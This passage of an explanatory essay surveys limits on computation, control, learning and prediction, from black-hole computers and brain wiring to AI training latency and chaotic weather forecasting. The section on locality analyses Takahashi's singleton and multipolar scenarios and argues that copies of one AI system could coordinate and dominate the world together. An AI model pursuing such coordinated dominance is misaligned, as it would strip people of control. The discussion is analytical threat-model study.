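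Lloyd instead considers squeezing a computer of fixed mass. He compares the time a signal takes to cross the machine with the average time a bit takes to flip. In his one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop", each bit flips about 10¹⁰ times in the time a signal takes to cross, so the machine suits only highly parallel work.

Compressing a one-kilogram computer does not change the number of operations it can perform per second, but it reduces the number of bits it can store, so each bit flips more often. At the extreme, the computer becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5×10⁻²⁷ metres. A signal then crosses it in (ln 2)/π, or about 0.22, of the time a bit takes to flip, so every bit can influence every other within a single operation. But the computer keeps only one part in 550 trillion of its original memory and would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Lloyd notes that no known technology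 could achieve this compression, and that physicists need a theory of quantum gravity to say whether a black hole can compute.

The physicist Stephen Hsu, in *Physical limits on information processing* (2006), asks how the maximum rate of computation grows with the size of a machine. His argument combines two limits. One is the quantum limit on speed, which allows a system with energy E at most 2E/πħ operations per second. The other is the hoop conjecture, proposed by the physicist Kip Thorne, which holds that anything becomes a black hole if too much energy occupies too small a region. For a sphere of radius R, the threshold is roughly

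E = Rc⁴/2G

where G is the gravitational constant. Putting this energy into the speed limit gives

operations per second ≤ c⁴R/(πħG)

or about 4×10⁷⁷ for each metre of radius. Hsu leaves out the numerical factors, but the derivation holds with them restored. Because volume grows as R³, the maximum rate grows only with the cube root of volume, so a machine needs eight times the volume to double it. The reason is that large objects must be more dilute than small ones if they are to avoid collapse.

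Hsu argues that natural processes also obey this bound. If every cubic metre of space could hold a fixed number of changing bits, the number of events inside a large region would grow with its volume. But most of those arrangements would contain so much energy that they would already have collapsed. Without them, the information in a region grows as R^(3/2) and the rate at which each bit changes falls as R^(−1/2), so the total rate of change is again proportional to R. *Information, information processing and gravity* (2007) repeats the derivation at greater length and adds that black holes appear to reach the bound exactly.

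The bound has weaknesses when applied to computers. The hoop conjecture remains unproven, although simulations of collapsing stars and calculations of particle collisions support it. Hsu also assumes that all of a machine's mass does useful work, and that each operation requires a new distinguishable state, an assumption that Jordan's counterexample puts in doubt. The main weakness is that the cube-root rule describes machines on the brink of collapse. A sphere with the density of water would reach that point only at a radius of about 400 million kilometres, nearly three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Below that size, doubling the volume at the same density still doubles the permitted number of operations, although heat and delay become a problem long before a machine gets that large.

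### Planet-sized minds

Sandberg sketches three machines that strike the balance differently. People on a futurist mailing list in the early 1990s called such machines "Jupiter brains", though they don't have to be the size of Jupiter.

| Design | Form | Typical internal delay | Delay in operating cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | Cold diamond-like sphere, 9,000 km in radius | 0.04 seconds | 4×10¹⁰ |
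| Uranos | Swarm of structures around the Sun, at the Earth's distance | 11 minutes | 7×10¹⁴ |
| Chronos | Sphere of quark matter, 100 km in radius | 0.0004 seconds | 3×10²⁰ |

Zeus would have almost twice the mass of the Earth, and most of it would be wiring. Its processing nodes are 0.3 millimetres wide, the distance light travels in one cycle of a trillionth of a second. Each node has about 100 links. Only about 1% of these go to remote nodes rather than neighbours, but they take up 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. The nodes form a layer a little over a kilometre thick around a planet-sized ball of connections.

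Zeus stays at 4 K, so it can radiate only 10¹⁰ watts, about the output of ten large power stations. At that power, Landauer's bound limits it to 2.6×10³² bit erasures a second. Sandberg puts the number of nodes at 5×10³⁷, which must be a mistake, since that many would fill more than 400,000 such spheres. The layer he describes would hold about 5×10²⁸ nodes. Each node would switch a trillion times a second but could erase only about 5,000 bits in that time, so nearly all its operations would have to be reversible.

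Uranos runs on sunlight and has a vast surface for cooling. It could erase around 10⁴⁶ bits a second, tens of trillions of times as many as Zeus, but a message between distant parts takes 11 minutes on average. Sandberg suggests combining the designs, so that the swarm processes data and cold spheres further out store its archives.

Chronos is the smallest of the three designs, but its delay is the longest when measured in its own cycles, because matter as dense as an atomic nucleus could switch so quickly. It would also collapse under its own gravity. Sandberg gives it a mass of 5×10³⁵ kilograms and relies on rotation to hold it up, but a body of that mass becomes a black hole once its radius is smaller than about 740,000 kilometres. Chronos has a radius of 100 kilometres, and rotation could not make up the difference.

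The designs allow for far more computation than a human brain can perform. They also suggest that a very large machine would be more like a society than a single person thinking quickly, with small groups acting fast and the whole acting slowly. In his blog post, Sandberg concludes that asteroid-sized computers would be far easier to build than planet-sized ones, and that any planet-sized system would either compute reversibly or consist mostly of storage.

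### Wiring, speed and noise in brains

The same trade-off applies to brains, whose signals are slower. As Douglas Fox explains in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, larger brains tend to have larger neurons that sit further apart, so the axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, must be longer. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width raises its speed by only about 40%, while doubling its energy use and, at a given length, quadrupling its volume.

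If the bundle of axons between the two halves of the brain grew fast enough to preserve both connectivity and speed, the extra space it took up would push the halves apart and cancel the benefit. Axons do thicken as brains get larger, but not enough to make up for the longer distances, and the volume of wiring still grows faster than the volume of the tissue that does the computing. An elephant's brain has five million times the mass of a honeybee's, and signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it.

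Larger brains also divide into more specialised areas, with dense connections inside each area and few between them. The theoretical neurobiologist Mark Changizi interprets this as a way of coping with the shortage of connections, not as a sign of greater intelligence. The remaining long-distance links seem to be valuable. A brain-imaging study led by Emiliano Santarnecchi in 2014 found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs, although this correlation does not establish that the shorter paths caused the higher scores.

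Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, and primates have gone some way in this direction. A doubling of brain mass from one species to another brings about 60% more neurons in rodents, but roughly twice as many in primates. Humans have 86 billion neurons in a 1.4-kilogram brain. A brain that followed the rodent pattern would have to weigh 45 kilograms to hold as many.

Noise sets a lower limit on axon width. Axons produce electrical pulses by opening ion channels, which are protein gates that heat can also open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one opening at random makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, an axon has so few channels that a single one opening at random can set off a false pulse. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false pulses a second, and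 slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

Human brains may therefore be close to the best that neurons of this kind can do with a given volume and energy supply. Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit like the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead. Either way, the limit is specific to biological brains, because it depends on signals that travel at 100 metres a second, protein gates that heat can open, and a body that has to find enough food. Electronic machines also have problems with noise as their components shrink, but engineers can change the materials, the cooling and the power supply, whereas evolution can only modify what already exists.

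### How delay could limit AI training

Developers of large AI models spread each training run over tens of thousands of chips. The model processes a batch of text forward through its layers, then works backwards through them to calculate how to adjust its parameters. Many chips can share the arithmetic within a layer. But each layer needs the output of the one before it, and each batch has to wait for the adjustments from the previous batch.

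*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates how large a training run could get before these sequential steps took up all the available time. It puts the shortest possible time for one matrix multiplication, including communication between chips, at 9 millionths of a second. A model with 100 layers needs two multiplications per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Those 400 sequential multiplications take at least 3.6 thousandths of a second per batch.

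A three-month run therefore has time for about 2.2 billion batches. If each contains 4 million tokens (words or fragments of words), the model can learn from 8.6×10¹⁵ tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a scaling rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, so the model would have about 4×10¹⁴ parameters and take about 2×10³¹ FLOP to train. Beyond this "latency wall", extra chips would not help, because none of them could start its work sooner.

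Training starts to lose efficiency earlier, above about 10²⁸ FLOP, because data cannot move between and within chips quickly enough to keep them all busy. Adding chips still speeds up training, but each one contributes less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that the best connections available in 2024 could delay this loss of efficiency until about 10³⁰ FLOP.

The forecast's dates are based on the largest training runs, then at about 10²⁶ FLOP, continuing to grow 4.2-fold a year. Runs would then reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years, towards the end of 2027, and the latency wall in about seven. On the same trend, the largest runs of late 2026 would use about 2×10²⁷ FLOP, which is still too little to test even the first part of the forecast.

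The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. Because a longer run can train a larger model on more text, the limit grows with the square of the time available, so a six-month run could use four times as much computation as a three-month run. It also grows with the square of any reduction in delays, so cutting them tenfold would raise it a hundredfold, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that connections like today's could cut them further. They expect larger gains from algorithms that learn efficiently from bigger batches, or from models with fewer, wider layers. They do not know whether such methods would work, and they warn that their estimates could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

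The latency wall is thus a paradigm limit, specific to one way of training one kind of network. It also applies to a single training run. Developers can run many copies of a trained model at once, and copies working on separate problems don't need to synchronize.

### Does locality favour many minds over one?

If delay limits how large a closely integrated mind can be, the world might come to contain many machine minds and no dominant one. Koichi Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a translation of a Japanese paper from 2018, develops this possibility. He describes four long-run outcomes:

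- In the singleton scenario, one superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, which Takahashi defines as an effective answer to every move its opponents could make.
- In the multipolar scenario, such an advantage remains technically possible, but treaties or other outside factors prevent anyone from gaining it.
- In the ecosystem scenario, machines stop improving before any of them can dominate, and many agents depend on one another in a network that nobody can switch off.
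- In the upper-bound scenario, machines designed by humans never become able to act without human instructions.

Takahashi's case against a singleton starts from the claim that an agent can dominate its rivals only if it predicts their actions before they can respond. But the computation needed for many prediction problems grows very quickly with problem size, often exponentially, as in exhaustive search. A modest lead in hardware would therefore give little practical advantage, and Takahashi concludes that reliable dominance requires orders of magnitude more computing power than any rival has.

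An agent could seek that lead by taking over more computers, but these would be spread over a wider area, so messages between them would take longer. Takahashi considers whether an agent could avoid the delay by placing copies of itself around the world in advance, but the copies would still have to agree on what they know and what to do. He cites two theorems about computer networks. Under the CAP theorem, parts of a network that cannot communicate with each other cannot both keep answering requests and guarantee that their answers agree. Under the FLP theorem, if messages can take arbitrarily long, the failure of a single computer can prevent the rest from ever reaching agreement. Only a limited amount of computing power can therefore contribute to any decision that has a deadline.

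Takahashi presents these as branching points, not a forecast, and identifies some of the gaps himself. The network theorems describe what a system can guarantee, and real systems usually work around those limits by waiting for failed parts to recover. A lucky agent might also use a temporary lead to secure a permanent one before the others catch up.

Takahashi's argument about prediction is weaker than it looks, because capable planners seldom search exhaustively, and an agent that controls far more money, factories or weapons than its opponents doesn't need to foresee every move. His definition of a decisive advantage is also so strict that a system could do enormous harm without meeting it.

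Light-speed delays on Earth are also too short to protect people. A signal can travel to the opposite side of the planet and back in 0.13 seconds, which is faster than most human reactions and far faster than any government decision. Delay would matter more in a contest between machines, where a local system might act thousands of times before a distant one could reply. But a rival spread over the same area would have the same delays.

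The most serious gap in the argument is that locality makes it likely that large systems will have many centres of decision, but does not make those centres rivals. Copies of one system could agree on their aims and plans beforehand, act separately on local information and compare notes later, much as the branches of a bank follow one policy without consulting head office about each customer. Unless their goals drifted apart, they could dominate the world together even though no signal could unite them into a single fast-thinking mind.

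## Does the information a system receives limit how well it can act?

Faster and better-connected hardware helps a system use the information it has, but cannot supply information it never received. A machine with unlimited computing power would still have to guess if nothing it had observed was relevant to its choice. This limit is mathematical and applies to every design. How much it matters depends on how much information a capable system needs and how much it can collect.

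### Intelligence as selection

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), argued that acting intelligently means selecting well from a set of possibilities. His 1956 essay "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, points out that generating possible answers takes no intelligence. Ashby gives the example of a 13-symbol equation from trigonometry, which can be written as 73 binary digits if there are 50 symbols to choose from. Molecules in air turn left or right at random when they collide, and each turn can be read as a binary digit. He calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation's sequence more than 100,000 times a second. The hard part is picking the correct equation out of all the false ones.

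In *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby argued that people and machines alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. Picking one of N equally likely options is a selection of log₂N bits. In an example from Ashby's earlier work, he needs a plumber and chooses between the only two he knows, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby concluded that people could build machines more intelligent than themselves in the same way, by using a small selection to start a much larger one. But the secretary can make the larger selection only because the directory contains the number.

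Ashby's law of requisite variety applies this idea to control. Suppose a regulator has R possible responses to D possible disturbances, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With 1,000 disturbances and 10 responses, at least 100 outcomes remain. Ashby's 1958 paper *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* connects the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much error a correction channel can remove from a noisy message.

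The law is less restrictive when many disturbances have the same remedy. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement. These two actions are usually enough for it to find food and escape poisons, because moving away works against many dangers.

In 1964, Ashby also connected Bremermann's limit on the rate of computation to the control of complex systems, as *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (2019) recounts. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, Bremermann calculated that a computer with the mass of the Earth could process no more than about 10⁹³ bits in the age of the Earth. A set of 309 on-off switches has more possible states than that. But the 2019 article rejects the idea that learning must involve computation on this scale.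 A controller can usually treat many states alike. A thermostat, for example, responds to the temperature of a room and not to the positions of the air molecules.

### What feedback can add

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a more general limit in 2000. They measure uncertainty about a system's state by its entropy, H, which is log₂N bits if the system is equally likely to be in any of N states. Controlling a system generally requires reducing this uncertainty. Open-loop control acts without looking, as a handbrake does when it slows a car whatever its speed. Closed-loop control, or feedback, measures the state before choosing an action. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), showed that

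ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy with feedback, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without it, and I(X;C) is the information, in bits, that the controller C has gathered about the state X. Each bit of information can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Suppose the system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can leave it or flip it. If the controller can't read the bit, neither action makes the state more certain, so ΔH_open is zero. If it can, it flips a 1 and leaves a 0, which removes the whole bit of uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, extend the example to an unreliable sensor. If 11% of its readings are wrong, each supplies only half a bit of information. The controller leaves the system in the wrong state 11% of the time, and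 half a bit of uncertainty remains.

The proof splits feedback into two steps. Measurement first reduces the average uncertainty by I(X;C). The controller then acts, which can reduce the remaining uncertainty by no more than the best open-loop action could.

The open-loop term has to allow for actions that may work better after a measurement has narrowed the possibilities. For example, suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four trays, and a machine has two levers. The left lever moves a ball from tray 1 or 2 into tray 1 and leaves trays 3 and 4 alone. The right lever moves a ball from tray 3 or 4 into tray 1, but also moves a ball from tray 1 to tray 3 and from tray 2 to tray 4. Pulling either lever blindly reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.5. With one bit of information, about which pair of trays holds the ball, the machine can put it in tray 1 every time, a reduction of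 2 bits. Adding the half bit from a blind pull to the one bit of information would give a limit of 1.5 bits, which the machine exceeds. The longer paper therefore defines ΔH_open as the largest reduction a blind action can achieve from any starting uncertainty. That is 1 bit here, so the limit is 2 bits and the theorem holds.

Touchette and Lloyd also simulated a chaotic system, in which small errors grow at every step. The more precisely the sensor measured the state, the more tightly the controller could confine it, but never more tightly than the theorem allows. For the most unstable of four targets, the controlled range was always at least 1.7 times as wide as the sensor's measuring interval.

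They point out that their results do not depend on the laws of physics, so new hardware cannot overcome them. But the theorem is narrower than a cap on intelligence. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states it for a single round of measurement and action, and a controller that works in many rounds can gather new information in each. Low entropy also does not guarantee success, since a controller could make a system perfectly predictable by fixing it in a bad state. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Jean-Charles Delvenne and Henrik Sandberg later extended the analysis to other measures of cost.

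### A lock and ten bits

A lock with 20 switches, each up or down, has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible codes. Suppose all are equally likely. An agent that has learned the correct positions of ten switches has 10 bits of information about the code. The other ten switches have 1,024 equally likely arrangements, so however clever the agent is, its chance of opening the lock on the first try is 1/1,024.

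Better-chosen information would not improve these odds. If an accomplice who knows the code sends a 10-bit message, the agent can make at most 1,024 different first guesses, one for each possible message, and these cover only 1/1,024 of the codes. The odds can be better if 10 bits is only the average. If the accomplice sends the whole code half the time and nothing otherwise, the agent receives 10 bits on average but opens the lock about half the time.

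The odds also improve if the agent can do more than guess once. If it can keep trying, it will need about 513 attempts on average. If each switch clicks when it reaches the correct position, the agent can set the remaining ten correctly with at most ten tests. With bolt cutters, it can use open-loop control, because cutting the lock works whatever the code is. The limit of 1/1,024 applies only to a fixed set of observations and actions, and much of what people call intelligence consists of finding new ones. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice the clicks or think of the bolt cutters.

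### How much data the best learner needs

In an unfamiliar environment, an agent must learn the rules from observation. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to do this. His learner considers every program that could be generating what it observes. It gives a program of K bits a starting weight of 2^(−K) and discards the program if its predictions fail. AIXI learns about its environment this way.

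Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, summarises Solomonoff's guarantee for a learner that predicts sequences of 0s and 1s that follow a fixed rule. The learner's total number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence.

A simplified version, in which the learner always predicts the digit with more weight behind it, shows why. Whenever the learner is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong too, and it discards them. The weights initially add up to at most 1, so after m mistakes at most 2^(−m) is left. But the true program never fails and keeps its weight of 2^(−K), so m cannot exceed K. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

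No learner can avoid every error in a partly random environment, but Solomonoff's bound still limits the error that comes from not knowing the rules. On average, the squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones sum to at most about 0.35K.

Some mistakes are unavoidable when a system has to learn from data. Suppose a sequence starts with 1,000 coin tosses and then repeats them for ever. Any learner will get about 500 of the first 1,000 wrong, and a good one will make few mistakes afterwards. Genewein and colleagues treat Solomonoff's method as the limit of data efficiency because no other predictor makes fewer mistakes on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. A specialised program can still do better in a particular environment, for instance if it has the answers built in.

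Present AI systems seem to be far from this limit. Genewein and colleagues call the gap between the theory of AIXI and current practice significant, and they expect even a superintelligence that outperforms large organisations to be less data-efficient than AIXI. A comparison with people gives a rough sense of the room for improvement. Some collections of training text contain three trillion tokens, according to the report. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 30 years would take in about 330 million words, several thousand times fewer. The comparison is imperfect, because people also learn through their senses and inherit evolved brains, while language models memorise far more facts than any person. But if people can learn to reason from so much less text, the data needs of present models are probably a paradigm limit.

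The ideal also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. For a learner that only predicts, changing the language alters the number of errors by no more than a constant. For an agent that also acts, the choice can matter much more, as Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015. A badly chosen language can make AIXI start out nearly certain that any unfamiliar action leads to disaster, so it never tries one and never discovers its mistake. AIXI gets the highest possible score only if the score measures program length in the same language AIXI uses.

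### A proposed bound on generalisation

Bennett thinks this dependence reflects a deeper error, which he calls computational dualism. Theorists treat intelligence as a property of software, although what software does depends on the hardware that runs it. He instead proposes a bound that describes the whole physical system. He defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples, and a system's vocabulary as the set of facts about the world that the system can express.

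Bennett argues that a learner should choose the "weakest" rule that gives the right answers in the examples it has seen, meaning the one that is no more specific than necessary. Suppose a learner driver sees cars set off at green lights on a Monday and a Tuesday. Both "go on green" and "go on green on Mondays and Tuesdays" fit these examples, but the first rule is weaker and more likely to work on Wednesday. Bennett's upper bound is the performance of a system that uses the weakest correct rule in the best possible vocabulary. That vocabulary would have to include every fact about the world, so no finite machine can reach the bound. He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer, but more limited, than theorists have supposed.

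The proof assumes that every output is either correct or incorrect and that all tasks the vocabulary can express are equally likely. Bennett defends the second assumption by arguing that nothing in the environment favors some goals over others. But the tasks people care about are far from a random sample of all possible tasks, and a learner that exploits their regularities might do better on them than one that always picks the weakest rule. The proof also gives no numerical value for the bound, which applies equally to people because their vocabularies are finite too. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level, or to be safe if they pass it.

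### Could a shortage of data stop self-improvement?

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses the limits on learning to argue against an intelligence explosion. He starts from a formula by the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of doing so. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if effort and recalcitrance both double each time intelligence doubles, the system gains the same amount of intelligence every year, and there is no intelligence explosion.

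Benthall then considers how hard prediction is to improve, because most other skills depend on it. He models a predictor that uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new data. The predictor can improve in four ways.

| Source of improvement | Limit, according to Benthall |
|---|---|
| More accurate calculation | Exact use of Bayes' rule |
| Faster calculation | Speed of the hardware |
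| Better starting beliefs | Impossible to improve without data |
| Better data | No fixed bound; the difficulty depends on the environment |

A system that only rewrites its own code would eventually exhaust the gains from better calculation. Further progress would require outside hardware and data, and would slow if these became harder to obtain. Benthall concludes that regulators should pay more attention to computing hardware and data storage than to algorithms. He rejects Bostrom's scenario outright in his abstract, but concedes in the paper that the argument is not decisive.

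This argument shows that better algorithms have a limit, but its main weakness is that it doesn't show the limit is close. Applying Bayes' rule exactly to 100 yes-or-no unknowns can mean keeping track of about 10³⁰ combinations. Real systems have to approximate, which leaves much room for better approximations. In some fields, such as chess, a program also needs hardly any data beyond the rules, so it can improve through calculation alone.

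A system can also choose its experiments, and choosing well reduces the number it needs, but only up to a limit. Suppose that one of 1,024 blood samples is contaminated. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. Mixing drops from half of the samples and testing the mixture shows which half contains the contaminated one. Repeatedly halving the remaining samples in this way finds it in ten tests, about one-fiftieth as many. A test with two possible results supplies at most one bit, and identifying one sample among 1,024 takes ten bits, so no method can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests.

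Besides running its own experiments, a system can learn from data that others have collected. Genewein and colleagues point out that copies of an AI can share what they learn, so a million copies could gather about 2,700 years of experience in a day. Written records are more limited, and the report cites an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Models can generate more data, sometimes with a simulator, though training on it can make today's systems worse. Such data cannot add facts about the world that were in neither the model nor the simulator, but working through known facts can reveal their consequences. Records of other people's decisions can also mislead about cause and effect. If doctors gave a drug mainly to healthier patients, the records will make it look more effective than it is.

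Finally, a system can draw more from the data it already has by using lessons from one field as starting beliefs in another. Benthall treats starting beliefs as fixed, but this is true by definition only of the beliefs an agent holds before it has seen any data. Many people use dates as codes, and an agent that had learned this could try dates first on a new lock. If the owner of the 20-switch lock had encoded a date from the past 100 years, there would be about 36,500 possibilities instead of a million.

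Benthall's argument is strongest for questions that only slow experiments can answer. For example, testing whether a drug extends life takes years, however well a system designs the trial. Such delays would slow a system's progress but not cap how capable it could eventually become, since Benthall sets no limit on the data it could collect.

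## How far ahead can any system predict?

An agent that measures the world accurately today can lose track of it within days, because small errors grow in many systems. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object, and so could predict the future with certainty. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), part of a series by the research group AI Impacts, argues that no such intelligence is possible in our universe, however much computing power it has. It concludes that even a superintelligence could not do well at some tasks.

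### How errors grow in chaotic systems

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. An initial error δ becomes roughly δe^(λt) after a time t, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. This happens at the prediction horizon

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

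Because of the logarithm, each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same amount of time, 2.3/λ, which is 3.3 days if errors double every day. At that rate, an initial error of one thousandth of the tolerated error allows a forecast of 10 days, and one millionth allows 20. A 100-day forecast would require an initial error about 10³⁰ times smaller than the tolerated one.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) describes an object whose position is squared and then reduced by 1.9 every second. If the starting position is wrong by 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely extends the forecast to 74 seconds. Even if the error is only the Planck length, 1.6×10⁻³⁵ metres, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable distance, the forecast lasts only about two and a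 half minutes.

The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. That conclusion is too broad. People rarely know the position of anything to within the width of an atom, so a better observer could often be many orders of magnitude more precise. Errors also grow at very different rates in different systems. Planetary orbits are chaotic too, but errors in them take millions of years to grow, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

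### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how far ahead a ball's path can be predicted on a simplified pinball table. The ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, separated by gaps L of 5 centimetres. The player wants to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible.

Consider two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit a disk at slightly different points, where its curved surface faces in directions that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least

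(2L/R) × d = 5d

apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres has grown to 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disk. If one ball hits the centre of a disk, the other misses it.

The same rule gives the horizon for other levels of precision:

| Initial error in position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
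| 0.1 millimetres | 3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6 |
| 10 nanometres | 9 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 22 |

Heninger ends the series at the atom, arguing that under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, locating the ball more precisely would make its velocity less certain. This is too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. The principle limits the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum, so a heavy ball can have a very small uncertainty in both position and velocity. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the best compromise is an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, so quantum uncertainty ends the series after about 22 bounces. The practical limit is still near 12, because heat jostles the atoms in the surfaces of the ball and the disks. The correction makes little difference to Heninger's argument, since ten million times more precision adds only ten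 bounces.

Using quantum equations does not help either. As Heninger explains, the quantum wave that describes the ball spreads as fast as the classical error does. After a few more bounces, the wave covers the whole table, and the theory gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

### Where the two-week limit on weather forecasts comes from

Weather may have a stricter limit on prediction than pinball. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a famous model of chaos in 1963, but Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that the model's equations do not describe how air flows at different scales affect one another. Lorenz took up that problem in a 1969 paper, proposing that in a fluid with many scales of motion, two almost identical states can become completely different within a fixed time, however small the initial difference.

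Small eddies change faster than large ones, so errors in a gust quickly spoil the forecast of a thundercloud, which more slowly spoils the forecast of a storm system. As a made-up example, suppose an error needs five days for its last doubling in size, and each earlier doubling took 60% as long as the one after it. The times are 5, 3, 1.8, 1.08 days and so on, and they add up to 12.5 days even if the scales keep getting smaller forever. In pinball, each gain in precision adds a fixed number of bounces to the forecast, but here each gain adds less time than the one before, and no amount of precision extends the forecast past 12.5 days.

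Lorenz's simple model put the limit at slightly over two weeks. Jule Charney and colleagues had already reached the same figure in a 1966 report. They found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, or grew about sevenfold in two weeks. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* retraces this history and argues that these results do not rule out longer forecasts.

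More recent simulations give slightly higher figures. In one, cutting the initial errors to a tenth kept forecasts for the middle latitudes useful for about 15 days. In others, errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Today's measurement errors are large enough that the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of the very smallest errors, is not yet the main obstacle. Better measurement could therefore add several days to the range of useful forecasts.

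### Skill at a month, with the answer known

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on decades of weather records. They ran a GraphCast forecast from ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather, and compared it with what actually happened. They then calculated which changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated the process many times.

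They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjusted starting states cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the procedure to 32 days. Those forecasts met a common standard of practical usefulness for 27.5 days and remained significantly better than forecasts from the original data for 33 days.

The procedure needs to know the weather it is predicting, so these are not forecasts in the usual sense. Vonich and Hakim argue that if the smallest errors ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting state should give accurate predictions for a month, however it was found. Since such states exist, they suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly.

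A different explanation is that the procedure adjusted the starting state to suit GraphCast. The procedure can change about 10.8 million numbers in that state, and errors in GraphCast double roughly once a day, so a small change at the start has a large effect weeks later. Vonich and Hakim had to store the starting state with extra digits to get past 14 days, because the adjustments became too fine for 32-bit numbers. They also gave the adjusted states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day.

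*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers a third interpretation, that the procedure picks out large, slowly changing patterns that really are predictable for longer. If so, the procedure should also work with other weather models, but so far the month-long result comes only from GraphCast.

### AI models that miss the butterfly effect

The main objection to the month-long result is that GraphCast may not reproduce the rapid growth of small errors that limits real forecasts. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran an AI model from almost identical starting states and found that the differences grew far more slowly than in physics-based models. They tested more systems in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2026) and found that some showed no rapid early growth,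 while others showed it only because of numerical noise. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also reproduce this early growth poorly.

Vonich and Hakim accept that GraphCast lacks this rapid error growth but suggest that the real atmosphere may also lack it at large scales. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, instead attribute its absence in GraphCast to the training data. Weather records leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so a network trained on them learns a smoother atmosphere than the real one. They tested this explanation using equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast well and showed no butterfly effect.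 Networks trained on the full data did show rapid error growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

Pangu-Weather followed the same pattern. It comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version showed no butterfly effect and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the 1-hour version showed something like one and gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may instead come from the error added at each step, since the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps.

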